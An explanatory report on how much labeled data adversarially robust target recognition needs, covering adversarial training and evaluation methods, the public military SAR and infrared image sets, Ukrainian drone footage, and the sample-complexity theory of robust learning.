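# How much data adversarially robust target recognition needs, and whether scarce military imagery can supply it

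## What robust learning and target recognition are

In automatic target recognition, a computer program names the objects in sensor images, usually military vehicles, aircraft or ships. The program is now usually a neural network trained on images labeled with the correct names. Robust learning is the branch of machine learning that trains such networks to keep giving the right answer when an opponent has altered the input. It often needs more labeled images than ordinary learning does, and there may be few of a given military vehicle.

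### The classifier and its input

A target classifier might receive a radar image of a T-72, a Soviet-designed tank, that an earlier stage of the system has cut out of a larger scene. If the image is 128 pixels on a side, with one brightness value from 0 to 255 per pixel, the input is a list of 16,384 numbers. The classifier, a neural network, passes them through many layers of arithmetic and produces one score per class, say 4.1 for "T-72", 2.9 for "BMP-2" (an infantry fighting vehicle) and less for the various trucks. It then picks the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the loss, a quantity that is large when the correct class gets a low score. The classifier can choose only among the classes in its training set, so it gives one of those labels even to a vehicle of another type.

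The sensor determines what the 16,384 numbers measure. A visible-light camera records sunlight that the tank reflects, normally in three color channels, and is of little use in darkness or under cloud. A thermal camera records infrared radiation that the tank emits. The thermal image changes with the weather, the time of day and how recently the engine ran, so the same tank can stand out from the ground in the evening and blend into it the next morning.

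Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out its own pulses and combines the echoes along the sensor's path into an image, day or night and through cloud. A SAR image of a T-72 tank shows a cluster of bright points where metal plates and corners send the pulse straight back, a dark shadow where the pulse did not reach, and a grain called speckle over everything, so it looks little like a photograph. If the tank turns by a few degrees, some of the bright points vanish and others appear. A handful of SAR images therefore covers less of a vehicle's possible appearance than the same number of photographs would. Labeling the images also takes an expert or a record of which vehicle was where.

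### Perturbations, budgets and the two accuracies

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a classifier err. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how training data affects robustness, distinguishes evasion attacks, which alter the input to a trained model, from poisoning attacks, which corrupt its training set. Adversarial perturbations are used in evasion attacks.

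The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the opponent may make, as measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for small photographs, which is 8 steps on the scale of 0 to 255, and 4/255 for larger ones. Its ℓ2 budget for small photographs is 0.5, on a scale where white is 1. Budgets in different norms are not directly comparable. For example, a shift of 8/255 in every pixel of the tank image has an ℓ2 length of about 4.

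Such a slight change can matter because its effects add up across pixels. Suppose, to simplify, that the lead of the "T-72" score over the "BMP-2" score is a weighted sum of 16,384 pixels, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.01, and that the lead is 1.2. An opponent who shifts every pixel by 8/255 in the harmful direction lowers the sum by 16,384 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 5.1, so the classifier labels the tank a BMP-2. Random noise of the same size typically moves the sum by only about 0.04, because most of it cancels out. This fits an observation in *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on provably stable networks, that adversarial perturbations take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance unless they are large.

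Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under every allowed perturbation. Brau and colleagues write it as a probability over images X with correct labels Y:

Acc(f, ε) = P[ f(X) = Y, and f(x′) = f(X) for every x′ within ε of X ]

Robust accuracy equals standard accuracy when the perturbation limit ε is 0, and it cannot rise as ε grows. An image counts as an error if even one allowed perturbation makes the model misclassify it, and there are too many perturbations to list.

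CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small color photographs in ten classes, gives an idea of the usual accuracy levels. Its most robust listed model has a standard accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The best model without robust training reaches 99.5% on unaltered images. Some of the gap in standard accuracy comes from network design. When Bunzel compared 96 robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a related design, the robust models' standard accuracy was 7.6 percentage points lower on average.

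### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put in its place the worst loss that an opponent could cause around each image:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss. E is the average over all the images the classifier might receive. In practice the average covers only the training set, which is why the amount of data matters.

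The inner maximization is the opponent's task, and for a deep network nobody can solve it exactly at a useful scale. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it by repeating one rule:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L) ]

The sign of the gradient ∇L at each pixel shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel would raise the loss. Every pixel moves by a fixed step α in that direction. The projection Π then moves any pixel that has exceeded the budget back to the limit. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 brightness levels and seven steps of 2 levels each, from a random starting point.

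Under these settings, a pixel of the tank image with brightness 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 117 and the gradient points toward brightening at every step, the pixel goes to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The sixth step would take it to 129, so the projection sets it to 128, where it stays. The other 16,383 pixels change at the same time, each getting brighter or darker according to its own gradient.

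In the outer minimization, the network trains on the perturbed image, still labeled "T-72", and adjusts its weights to lower the loss on it. The weights will be different the next time the image comes up, so the attack has to be computed again. Seven attack steps and one weight update take eight gradient computations, where ordinary training needs one.

Danskin's theorem justifies updating the weights at the worst-case image, but its conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, and PGD finds the worst case only approximately. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on observing that the loss still fell steadily. They also found that the network must be large enough. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task sometimes gave every image the same label when trained against PGD.

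### Attack-based scores and certified scores

Evaluators also use PGD to test models. Computing the exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce and colleagues note, so no known method does it efficiently as networks grow. Evaluators instead attack each test image and count how many the model still classifies correctly. Some of those images might fall to a better attack, so the score is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for that test set.

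Accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound on a network's true robust accuracy, and how close the bound is depends on the attack. One CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on unaltered images. With the same perturbation budget for each attack, it scored 56.1% under a single-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

Gradient masking is a worse hazard, in which the network's gradients give the attacker no usable direction even though harmful perturbations exist. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, explained one way this can happen. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant changes no decisions, but on confidently classified images it makes the loss so flat that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD makes no progress. On one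 published defense, a PGD attack with the usual loss left 79.67% of the test images correctly classified, while a set of four attacks left 40.22%.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced as a minimum test for any new defense, combines these four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that doesn't change when the model's outputs are rescaled. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. The fourth uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for 48 of 49 published models, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them.

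RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard attack, excludes some kinds of model on which standard attacks are unreliable, and lists a lower robust accuracy when any other attack finds one. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of PGD testing, still treats sensitivity to attack settings as a concern. Robust accuracy measured with a few steps of PGD is not comparable to robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack, even at the same ε.

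A certificate approaches the true value from below. It is a proof, for one image, that no perturbation under a stated size changes the classifier's answer. In randomized smoothing, the classifier labels many copies of the tank image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of strength σ, and the majority decides. Let p be the share of copies labeled "T-72" and q the share of the runner-up. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) contains a proof that the majority cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

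R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and a vote of 90% to 10%, R is about 0.32. Spread evenly over the tank image, that is less than one brightness level per pixel. The vote shares are estimates from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence. Other networks have a built-in limit on how fast their scores can change with the input, and Brau and colleagues show that for these the lead of the winning score, divided by a known constant, gives a guaranteed radius directly.

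A certificate proves only that a prediction is stable, so a network that mistakes a tank for a truck can have a valid certificate for "truck". Certified accuracy therefore counts only test images that the classifier gets right and for which the proof covers the whole budget. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified score and the attack score, and the gap between those two scores varies widely. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, measured all three scores on an adversarially trained network and on a second network trained from it with provability as a goal. Croce and Hein give an example from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

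| Network | Budget (ℓ∞) | Standard accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained (Melis and colleagues) | 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, trained for provability (Melis and colleagues) | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| MNIST, trained for provability (Croce and Hein) | 0.3 | 98.38% | 93.96% | 93.32% |

The "about 0%" is based on ten images, and the proof software could not determine whether the network was robust on any of them within its limit of 1,000 seconds. This is not evidence that the network is weak, and its true robust accuracy may well be close to 41.99%. The second network's robust accuracy is known to within a point, but its standard accuracy is almost 20 points lower.

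### Whether a robust classifier exists, and whether the data can teach it

Sample complexity is the number of training examples needed to reach a given error with a given confidence. The definition includes confidence because a training set is a random draw, and an unlucky draw can lead any method to a poor model. For example, the sample complexity might be the number of labeled images a training set must hold so that 95 out of 100 such sets yield a robust accuracy of at least 90%.

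The robust generalization gap is robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on new data, and a large gap is a sign of too little training data. Both accuracies have to be measured under the same attack; *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) uses ten steps of PGD for each. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 until it fully fitted the training images, even under attack. On test images, its accuracy was 47% under attack, a gap of about 50 points, and about 87% without an attack. On MNIST the gap was small.

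Robust accuracy on new images can also be low because no classifier could do better, in which case more data will not help. Suppose a T-72 image and a BMP-2 image differ by no more than 2ε in any pixel. The image halfway between them is then within the perturbation budget ε of both. Whatever label a classifier gives that image, it will be wrong for at least one of the two vehicles. Only a sharper sensor or a smaller budget would help.

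If instead all possible images of different vehicles lie more than 2ε apart, a robust classifier exists. It labels each input with the vehicle shown in the nearest possible image. But that rule requires knowing all possible images, and a training set contains only a few of them. Schmidt and colleagues constructed a mathematical model in which a robust classifier exists and one example is enough to learn good standard accuracy, but robust accuracy provably requires many more examples.

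For photographs, the usual perturbation budgets are small enough that the correct label should not change. People still name the perturbed images correctly, which suggests that a robust classifier exists. This is harder to check for SAR images, because few people can read them by eye.

### Pixel changes, camouflage and decoys

These definitions assume an attacker who edits pixel values, usually with full knowledge of the network's weights. For the tank image, the attacker would need access to the data between the sensor and the classifier. An army that wants to hide a tank changes the appearance of the tank itself, for example with netting or foliage. This can change thousands of pixels by far more than 8 brightness levels, and robust accuracy at 8/255 gives no bound on the errors that result. An inflatable decoy requires no change to the image, and the classifier may not have "decoy", the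 correct label, among its classes.

Researchers still use small pixel changes as a mathematical test case because defining the allowed changes exactly makes proofs and fair comparisons possible. Croce and colleagues themselves call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) disputes the practical value of the usual test. In its experiments, even simple detectors identified AutoAttack's perturbations at 8/255 almost perfectly, and detection appeared to get easier as image resolution rose, so results on small photographs may carry over poorly to larger images.

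A robust accuracy of 75% means that a classifier correctly labeled three quarters of the images in one test set under the attacks tested, at one attack budget. It is not an estimate of the share of vehicles the classifier would identify correctly in combat, which could be higher or lower.

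## How many labeled images of military vehicles exist

CIFAR-10, a set of photographs used in much of the research on robustness, has 5,000 training images per class. In the most common radar experiment on military vehicles, most classes have fewer than 300, and the images in each of those classes all show one individual vehicle.

### The public image sets

That experiment uses MSTAR, a set of SAR images that the US Air Force and the defense research agency DARPA released in the late 1990s. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that more than half of recent studies of radar target recognition still rely on it. *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, lists the MSTAR images by vehicle serial number. An airborne radar recorded them near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996. Excluding those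 of a reference object, the public release has 14,557 images of 22 vehicles: eleven T-72 tanks, three BMP-2s and one vehicle of each of eight other types. Adding up the list gives 6,694 images of T-72s, more than CIFAR-10 has in any class, and between 429 and 1,415 of each of the other nine types.

Most experiments use only part of MSTAR. They train on images taken at a depression angle (the radar's angle below the horizontal) of 17° and test on images taken at 15°. With one vehicle per class, as in *Learning Efficient Representations for Enhanced Object Detection on Large-scene SAR Images* (2022), each class has 232 to 299 training images and 195 to 274 test images. A larger version adds two more BMP-2s and two more T-72s, for a total of 3,671 training and 3,203 test images. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey, found more than 17 versions of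 the standard ten-class and three-class experiments, so two papers that report accuracy on MSTAR may have used different images. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Classifiers for SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) lists 27,000 MSTAR training images, more than the whole public release contains, presumably because it counts altered copies.

SAMPLE, a 2019 dataset, pairs measured images from the MSTAR program with simulated ones. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) reports that SAMPLE has 806 training pairs and 539 test pairs in ten classes, or about 135 measured images per class. The images cover only headings from 10° to 80°, about a fifth of a full circle. Five of the classes are American vehicles, such as the M1 tank, that are not in the public MSTAR release.

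Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. They report 194,324 images of 40 vehicle types, all civilian. Shaya (2026) points out in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* that this total counts every image twice, once in the radar's line-of-sight coordinates and once projected onto the ground. The release has 97,375 separate images, or about 2,430 per type. Many of these repeat the same view in a different frequency band or polarization (orientation of the radar wave). In the sandstone scene, the radar recorded 40 types at 12 headings and 4 depression angles, in two bands and four polarizations. These combinations account for all 15,360 sandstone images in the release, but each type appears from only 48 positions.

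The US Army's Night Vision and Electronic Sensors Directorate (NVESD) recorded the best-known public thermal dataset in 2006, according to *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024). SENSIAC, a military sensing information center, released it to the public in August 2008. *Deep Transductive Transfer Learning for Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) describes ten vehicle classes filmed at distances of 1 to 5 kilometers, in 189 infrared and 97 visible-light videos of 1,800 frames each. *FDCT* (2025) gives the same two frame totals but lists the larger one as visible-light. The smaller total is probably the visible-light one, because visible-light cameras need daylight. If each vehicle was filmed in infrared at nine distances, by day and by night, it would have 18 infrared videos, or about 32,000 frames.

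| Set | Year | Sensor | Classes | Images per class | Distinct vehicles per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, one-vehicle version | recorded 1995–96 | airborne SAR | 10 | 232–299 training, 195–274 test | 1 |
| SAMPLE (measured part) | 2019 | airborne SAR | 10 | about 81 training, 54 test | 1 |
| ATRNet-STAR | 2025 | SAR on a drone | 40, all civilian | about 2,430 | apparently 1 |
| NVESD set (infrared part) | recorded 2006 | thermal camera | 10 | about 32,000 video frames | apparently 1 |
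| CIFAR-10, for comparison | 2009 | color photographs | 10 | 5,000 training, 1,000 test | mostly a new object in each image |

### Many images of one vehicle

The infrared set has over five times as many images per class as CIFAR-10, but far less variety. In each video, the vehicle drives two full circles, according to *Multiple View Generation and Classification of Mid-wave Infrared Images using Deep Learning* (2020). It therefore turns an average of 0.4° between frames, and the second circle repeats the headings of the first. All 32,000 frames of the T-72 apparently show the same tank.

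In MSTAR, successive images of a vehicle are between one and two degrees apart on average, and Shaya treats neighboring ones as near-duplicates. A network would not learn how T-72s differ from one another by training on more images of the same tank. MSTAR's eleven T-72s vary in version, external fuel barrels and reactive armor (explosive blocks fixed to the hull), but the one-vehicle experiment leaves out ten of them. The standard test does not check whether a network can handle such differences either. Its images show vehicles with the same serial numbers as those in the training set, as *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) notes, so an accuracy of 99% mostly measures how well a network recognizes the same individual vehicles from two degrees lower. Near-duplicate images also make a test score less precise than the number of images suggests.

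The ground around a vehicle repeats as well. Shaya set the central 96 by 96 pixels of each MSTAR image to zero, which removed the vehicle and left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Earlier researchers had traced this effect to ground that looks the same in the training and test images.

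ATRNet-STAR has five scenes, but a network still classified 63.3% of its images correctly with the vehicle removed, against 2.5% for guessing. Shaya also trained a network on the 19,584 images from the two simple scenes. It scored 96.8% on held-out images from those scenes and 22.8% on the three cluttered ones. Training and testing on the vehicle alone raised accuracy on the cluttered scenes to 30.8%, so the background caused some of the loss, but most of it remained. The count of 19,584 images therefore greatly overstates how much data there is for learning what a vehicle looks like in a new place.

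### Why labels cost so much

A labeled radar image of a foreign tank is harder to get than a photograph of a car, because someone has to obtain the tank, or find one whose type is certain, and fly a radar past it. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* calls collecting and labeling such data "prohibitively expensive" and gives the cost of flights as the likely reason MSTAR was still the standard dataset after more than 20 years.

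Collecting and labeling images takes a long time even for vehicles that anyone can buy. The work on ATRNet-STAR ran from April 2023 to October 2024, and Liu and colleagues hired a company to fly the drone and label the images. The drone flew polygons around the parked vehicles, mostly at night, at altitudes of 120 to 400 meters. The labelers had ordinary photographs and records of where each vehicle stood, but still could not label some vehicles because buildings or trees hid too much of them. An enemy vehicle in the field has no parking record, so an analyst has to identify it from the image alone.

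Each added viewing condition multiplies the number of images needed. One vehicle at 72 headings, 4 depression angles and 5 scenes requires 1,440 images, even with its hatches and turret in a single position. Small parts matter because the radar wavelength is about 3 centimeters, and the computer models used for SAMPLE had to match the real vehicles' doors, hatches and equipment at that scale. Thermal images add further conditions. The Eglin Signature Data Center, a US Air Force archive of sensor recordings, covers vehicles cold and parked, running and parked, and in motion, throughout the day and night and against various backgrounds, as Knight reports in *Infrared Imagery Datasets* (2020).

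Recognition accuracy falls when training images skip some of these conditions. In an experiment by Shaya with ATRNet-STAR, every network was trained on 230 images per class, and only the depression angles varied. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° from the test angle, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. In another test, most classes had training images at the test angle, but a few did not. At a gap of 45°, accuracy on those few classes was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no class had images at the test angle, because the network assigned most of their images to the better-covered classes. A military would face the same problem if it had imaged its own vehicles from every side but a foreign vehicle from only a few angles.

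These are all standard accuracies. None of the networks faced an opponent who altered the images.

Fein-Ashley and colleagues, two of whom work at the US Army's research laboratory, write that owners seldom release radar target sets because the data are sensitive and hard to acquire. Only part of SAMPLE is public, but US government agencies and their contractors can use all of it.

### Ukraine's drone video

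Raw footage of military vehicles, by contrast, is now plentiful. DefenseScoop's *Data from half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage* (June 2026) reported that Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia data-labeling company, had added more than 500,000 hours of it to its library. The company says the video is already labeled, and Kertai's *Automating Drones* (2026) reports that the labels cover object detection, vehicle classification and activity on the ground. The company does not disclose who supplies the video, and access is limited to approved US, Ukrainian and NATO users, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ВСУ передали тысячи часов видеозаписей боев для обучения ИИ союзников*.

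Ukraine also shares data directly. In March 2026, its defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a platform where allies can train models on what he called "millions of annotated images collected during tens of thousands of combat flights" (The Decoder, *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models*). Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, puts the footage at more than two million hours, with over five terabytes added daily. The Japan Times (2024) gave the same two figures 18 months earlier for OCHI, a nonprofit system that collects video from drone crews, so the total may be out of date.

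By August 2026, Ukraine's training platform, Avengers Labs, held five million frames, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames*. The frames show tanks, artillery, air-defense systems, infantry and drones. Mukhina (2026) reported in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* that Ukraine agreed in September to let up to 12 British companies train models on them, though the data is not allowed to leave its protected system.

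At 30 frames per second, 500,000 hours of video contain 54 billion frames, while five million labeled frames would make up about 46 hours. Frames picked from thousands of flights are far more useful than 46 hours of continuous video, because they show different vehicles in different places, but most will show common targets. If a rare vehicle appeared in one frame out of 100,000, five million frames would include 50 images of it, and all 50 could come from two seconds of video of a single vehicle.

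The shortage of labeled drone images may well be over for common Russian vehicles, but that does not extend to types that Russia rarely fields, other countries' vehicles or radar images. None of the reports gives the number of labeled images for any single vehicle type. Euromaidan Press reports that a system trained on the Avengers data detects about 70% of enemy targets in real time. Detecting a target is easier than telling a T-72 from a T-62, and the 70% figure does not measure accuracy under adversarial attack.

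The US Army has published even less about its data. In October 2026 it announced that its C5ISR Center, a research center for sensors and communications, had worked with an operational unit to test aided target recognition for drones. ExecutiveGov reports that the Army trains the recognition models on images of relevant targets from a range of environments, so that they can find camouflaged targets in poor conditions. The report does not give the number of images, the number of vehicle types or the models' accuracy.

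### What secrecy leaves unknown

Public datasets give only a lower limit on how many images militaries hold. Knight calls the Eglin center one of the larger US defense repositories of infrared and radar recordings, covering domestic and foreign vehicles. Much of the material is classified, and contractors need a government sponsor to request any of it. Knight gives no totals, so for a vehicle type missing from the public datasets, the archive might hold thousands of images of many individual vehicles, or a few dozen images from a single flight.

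The US military may have a shortage too. DSIAC, the Defense Department information center that distributes the NVESD set, has publicly asked for air-to-ground image sets, preferably infrared and with labeled objects, that defense researchers could use to develop AI. The appeal is undated and may reflect a lack of data that researchers can share freely rather than a lack of data altogether.

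## Proofs that robust learning can need far more data

In the mathematical model by Schmidt and colleagues, one example is enough for good standard accuracy, but the number needed for good robust accuracy grows with the size of the image. Prach and Lampert's *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a case with a much larger gap, where accurate classification needs no training data but robust classification needs exponentially many examples.

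### A model with two classes

Call the two classes in Schmidt and colleagues' model T-72 and BMP-2. An image is a list of d pixel values, which may be negative. The average T-72 image is an unknown list θ*, and the average BMP-2 image is its exact opposite, −θ*. Each individual image is its class average plus independent Gaussian noise of strength σ in every pixel:

x = y · θ* + σ · g

Here y is +1 for a T-72 and −1 for a BMP-2, and g is standard Gaussian noise. The ℓ2 length of θ* is √d, so a typical pixel of the average image has magnitude about 1. The noise level σ can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). In a 128-by-128-pixel image, d is 16,384 and d^(1/4) is about 11, so the noise in a single pixel can be several times as strong as the signal.

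The learning method flips the sign of every BMP-2 training image, then averages all the training images into a template. To classify a new image, it multiplies the image by the template pixel by pixel, adds up the products, and labels the image a T-72 if the sum is positive.

With high probability, a template made from one training image has a standard error of at most 1%. The number of examples n needed for a robust error of 1% is larger. For ℓ∞ perturbations with a budget ε of up to 1/4, it lies between two bounds:

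c · ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c′ · ε²√d

The constants c and c′ do not depend on d or ε. The upper bound applies to the template method, while the lower bound applies to every learning method, even one with unlimited computing power. If ε is tiny (below about 0.02 for a 128 × 128 image), one example is still enough.

### How small errors add up

The gap is easiest to explain with numbers. If the image is 128 × 128, every pixel of θ* is +1 or −1, and the noise σ is 7, then a template made from one training image is very poor. Each of its pixels is the correct value plus an error typically seven times larger.

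It still works on unaltered images. For a new T-72 image, each pixel adds 1 to the sum on average, so the sum averages 16,384. The errors in the template are independent of the noise in the new image, so their products mostly cancel, and the sum's standard deviation is only about 6,300. The sum falls below zero about 0.5% of the time.

An opponent can stop the errors from canceling. With ε = 1/4, the opponent moves every pixel by 1/4 in the direction opposite to the template's sign at that pixel, which lowers the sum by 1/4 of the total size of the template's pixels, including their errors. If the template were exact, its pixels would all have size 1 and the attack would lower the sum by 4,096 out of 16,384. In the template from one image, the average pixel has size 5.6, and the attack lowers the sum by about 23,100. More training images shrink the errors, so the attack lowers the sum by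 less.

| Training images | Average size of a template pixel | Loss from the attack | Average sum after the attack | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 23,100 | −6,700 | about 0.5% | about 86% |
| 3 | 3.3 | 13,600 | 2,800 | under 0.01% | about 23% |
| 6 | 2.4 | 9,900 | 6,500 | under 0.01% | about 1% |

In this example, a robust classifier needs about six times as much data as a standard one. The ratio grows with image size because a standard classifier can tolerate more noise in larger images, and more noise causes larger errors in the template, which the opponent can exploit.

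### Why no other method escapes

To rule out the possibility that averaging is simply a bad way to learn, Schmidt and colleagues looked at what anyone could know about θ* after seeing n examples. They assumed that each pixel of θ* is a random draw from a standard Gaussian. The best estimate of θ*, written m, is then the template multiplied by n/(n + σ²), which pulls it toward zero when data are scarce. Given only the training data, new T-72 images scatter around m and new BMP-2 images around −m, with the same spread.

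The opponent subtracts m from every T-72 image and adds m to every BMP-2 image. Both classes then have the same distribution, centered on zero, so no classifier can tell them apart. Every classifier averages 50% error, the same as one that always answers "T-72".

This attack is within the budget if no pixel of m is larger than ε. With few examples, m is small everywhere. Its typical pixel has size √(n/(n + σ²)), and the largest of d such pixels is about √(2 log d) times that. When σ² is about √d, the largest pixel stays below ε while n is below roughly ε²√d/log d, which gives the lower bound on the number of examples.

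The opponent needs the training data for this attack but not the classifier's weights. The same perturbation works on every T-72 image, so the bound also covers the case where nobody edits any image but the average T-72 image in the field differs from the average in the training set by up to ε per pixel in the worst direction.

The bound is on the number of labeled examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves that one labeled example suffices in this model if there are enough unlabeled ones.

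### Why the bounds are not a count of images

√d is 64 for a 64 × 64 image and 128 for a 128 × 128 image, so doubling the side of the image doubles the upper bound. The lower bound grows by a factor of about 1.7, because log d also rises a little.

In their appendix, Schmidt and colleagues give an explicit version of the upper bound: 64ε²√d examples are enough if σ is at most d^(1/4)/32. With ε = 1/4, this gives 256 images at 64 × 64 and 512 at 128 × 128. Any similarity to the 232 to 299 training images per class in the common MSTAR experiment is meaningless, because at 128 × 128 the condition limits the noise to about a third of the signal in each pixel, and with so little noise a single image is already enough for robust accuracy.

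The explicit lower bound is just as loose in the other direction. It guarantees failure only if n is at most ε²σ²/(8 log d). With ε = 1/4 and σ = d^(1/4), this limit is about 0.1 training images when each image is 128 × 128 pixels. It reaches one only when the images are about 1,940 pixels on a side. The proof therefore establishes how the need for data grows for very large images, but it does not rule out learning from one example when the images are crops of single vehicles.

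The budget is also on a different scale from the 8/255 used for photographs. In the model, the two class averages differ by about 2 in each pixel, so ε = 1/4 is an eighth of that difference. If average T-72 and BMP-2 images differed by 64 brightness levels per pixel, the equivalent budget would be 8 levels.

Real pixels are also correlated, whereas the model's noise is independent from pixel to pixel. If every 4 × 4 block of pixels shared a single value, noise included, a 128 × 128 image would contain only 1,024 independent values, and √d would be 32 instead of 128. Photographs may be far more redundant than that. From the distances between neighboring images, Prach and Lampert estimated that CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values each, behaves like data with about 28 dimensions.

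Correlation can also widen the gap. If two neighboring pixels share the same noise, subtracting one from the other cancels it and can expose a faint difference between the classes. A standard classifier can rely on that difference, but a small perturbation can erase it.

### How much separation survives the attack

Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, extended the analysis to noise with any pattern of correlation and to perturbations in any norm. One of their examples compares two problems, both with noise of strength 1 and a perturbation budget of 6/√d, or about 0.047 for a 128 × 128 image. The class average is 0.047 in every pixel in the first problem, and 6 in a single pixel and zero elsewhere in the second. Without an opponent, the lowest possible error rate is the same for both, well below one in a million.

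When the signal covers the whole image, the opponent can erase it by subtracting 0.047 from every pixel, and no classifier can then beat a coin flip, however much data it is trained on. The same attack only reduces a signal concentrated in one pixel from 6 to about 5.95, and a nearly perfect robust classifier exists. The two problems have the same pixel count and standard accuracy, so a developer can't use those figures to predict how hard robustness will be.

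Dan and colleagues measured the difficulty by r, the distance between the two class averages after the best attack, in units of the noise. The best possible learner's robust error exceeds the lowest achievable error by an amount of the order of

e^(−r²/8) · d/n

Without an attack, the same formula holds with the original distance. If an attack reduces the distance from 6 to 4, the extra error for a given n becomes about 12 times as large (e^2.5), so it takes roughly 12 times as many examples to reach the same error. Depending on the attack budget and the distance, the increase in the analysis ranges from a constant factor to one that is exponential in d.

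They also found that as the training set grows, the template approaches the best classifier for unaltered images, which is generally not the best one under attack. In their simulation with 50 dimensions, the template's robust error leveled off above the lowest achievable value as data was added, while a method that accounted for the attack kept improving.

Gaussian classes always overlap a little, but images of different vehicles may not. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020) studied linear classifiers, which separate classes with a flat boundary, on classes with a clear gap between them. They found that the extra data needed for robustness depends on how much wider the gap is than the minimum needed to withstand the opponent's changes.

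If the gap is only just wide enough for a robust classifier to exist, there is exactly one boundary that works. Locating it takes training examples close to the edge of each class, in a number that grows with the dimension. For any learning method, there are such problems where the robust error is at least of order d/n, while a standard classifier achieves an error of order 1/n, because any boundary inside the gap will do. (Bounds for the worst possible distribution are of order d/n with or without an opponent, but these problems are much easier than the worst case when nobody attacks.)

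If the gap is wider than necessary, the dimension drops out. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved this with a small version of adversarial training that changes the weights only when the current classifier gets the perturbed example wrong. The robust error is at most of order

(D/γ)² / n

where γ is the distance from the boundary that remains after the attack and D is the diameter of the data, perturbations included. Halving γ quadruples the number of examples this guarantee requires, but adding pixels changes nothing unless it changes D or γ. A pair of vehicles that look very different to the sensor could therefore be cheap to separate robustly even in a large image, and a T-72 and a similar tank could be expensive.

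### Pixels with only two values

The kind of values pixels take can also remove the penalty. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every pixel is either +1 or −1. Each class has a fixed pattern, and the BMP-2 pattern is the T-72 pattern with every sign flipped. Each pixel in an image matches its class's pattern with probability 1/2 + τ, independently of the others.

One example is again enough for a standard error of 1%, provided τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4). At τ = 0.11, which is sufficient for a 128 × 128 image, a pixel matches its class pattern only 61% of the time. Linear classifiers, such as the template method, need more data to be robust, much as in the Gaussian model. For budgets comparable to τ, the number of examples they need grows roughly as √d, and beyond 3τ their robust error is at least 1/6 with any amount of data.

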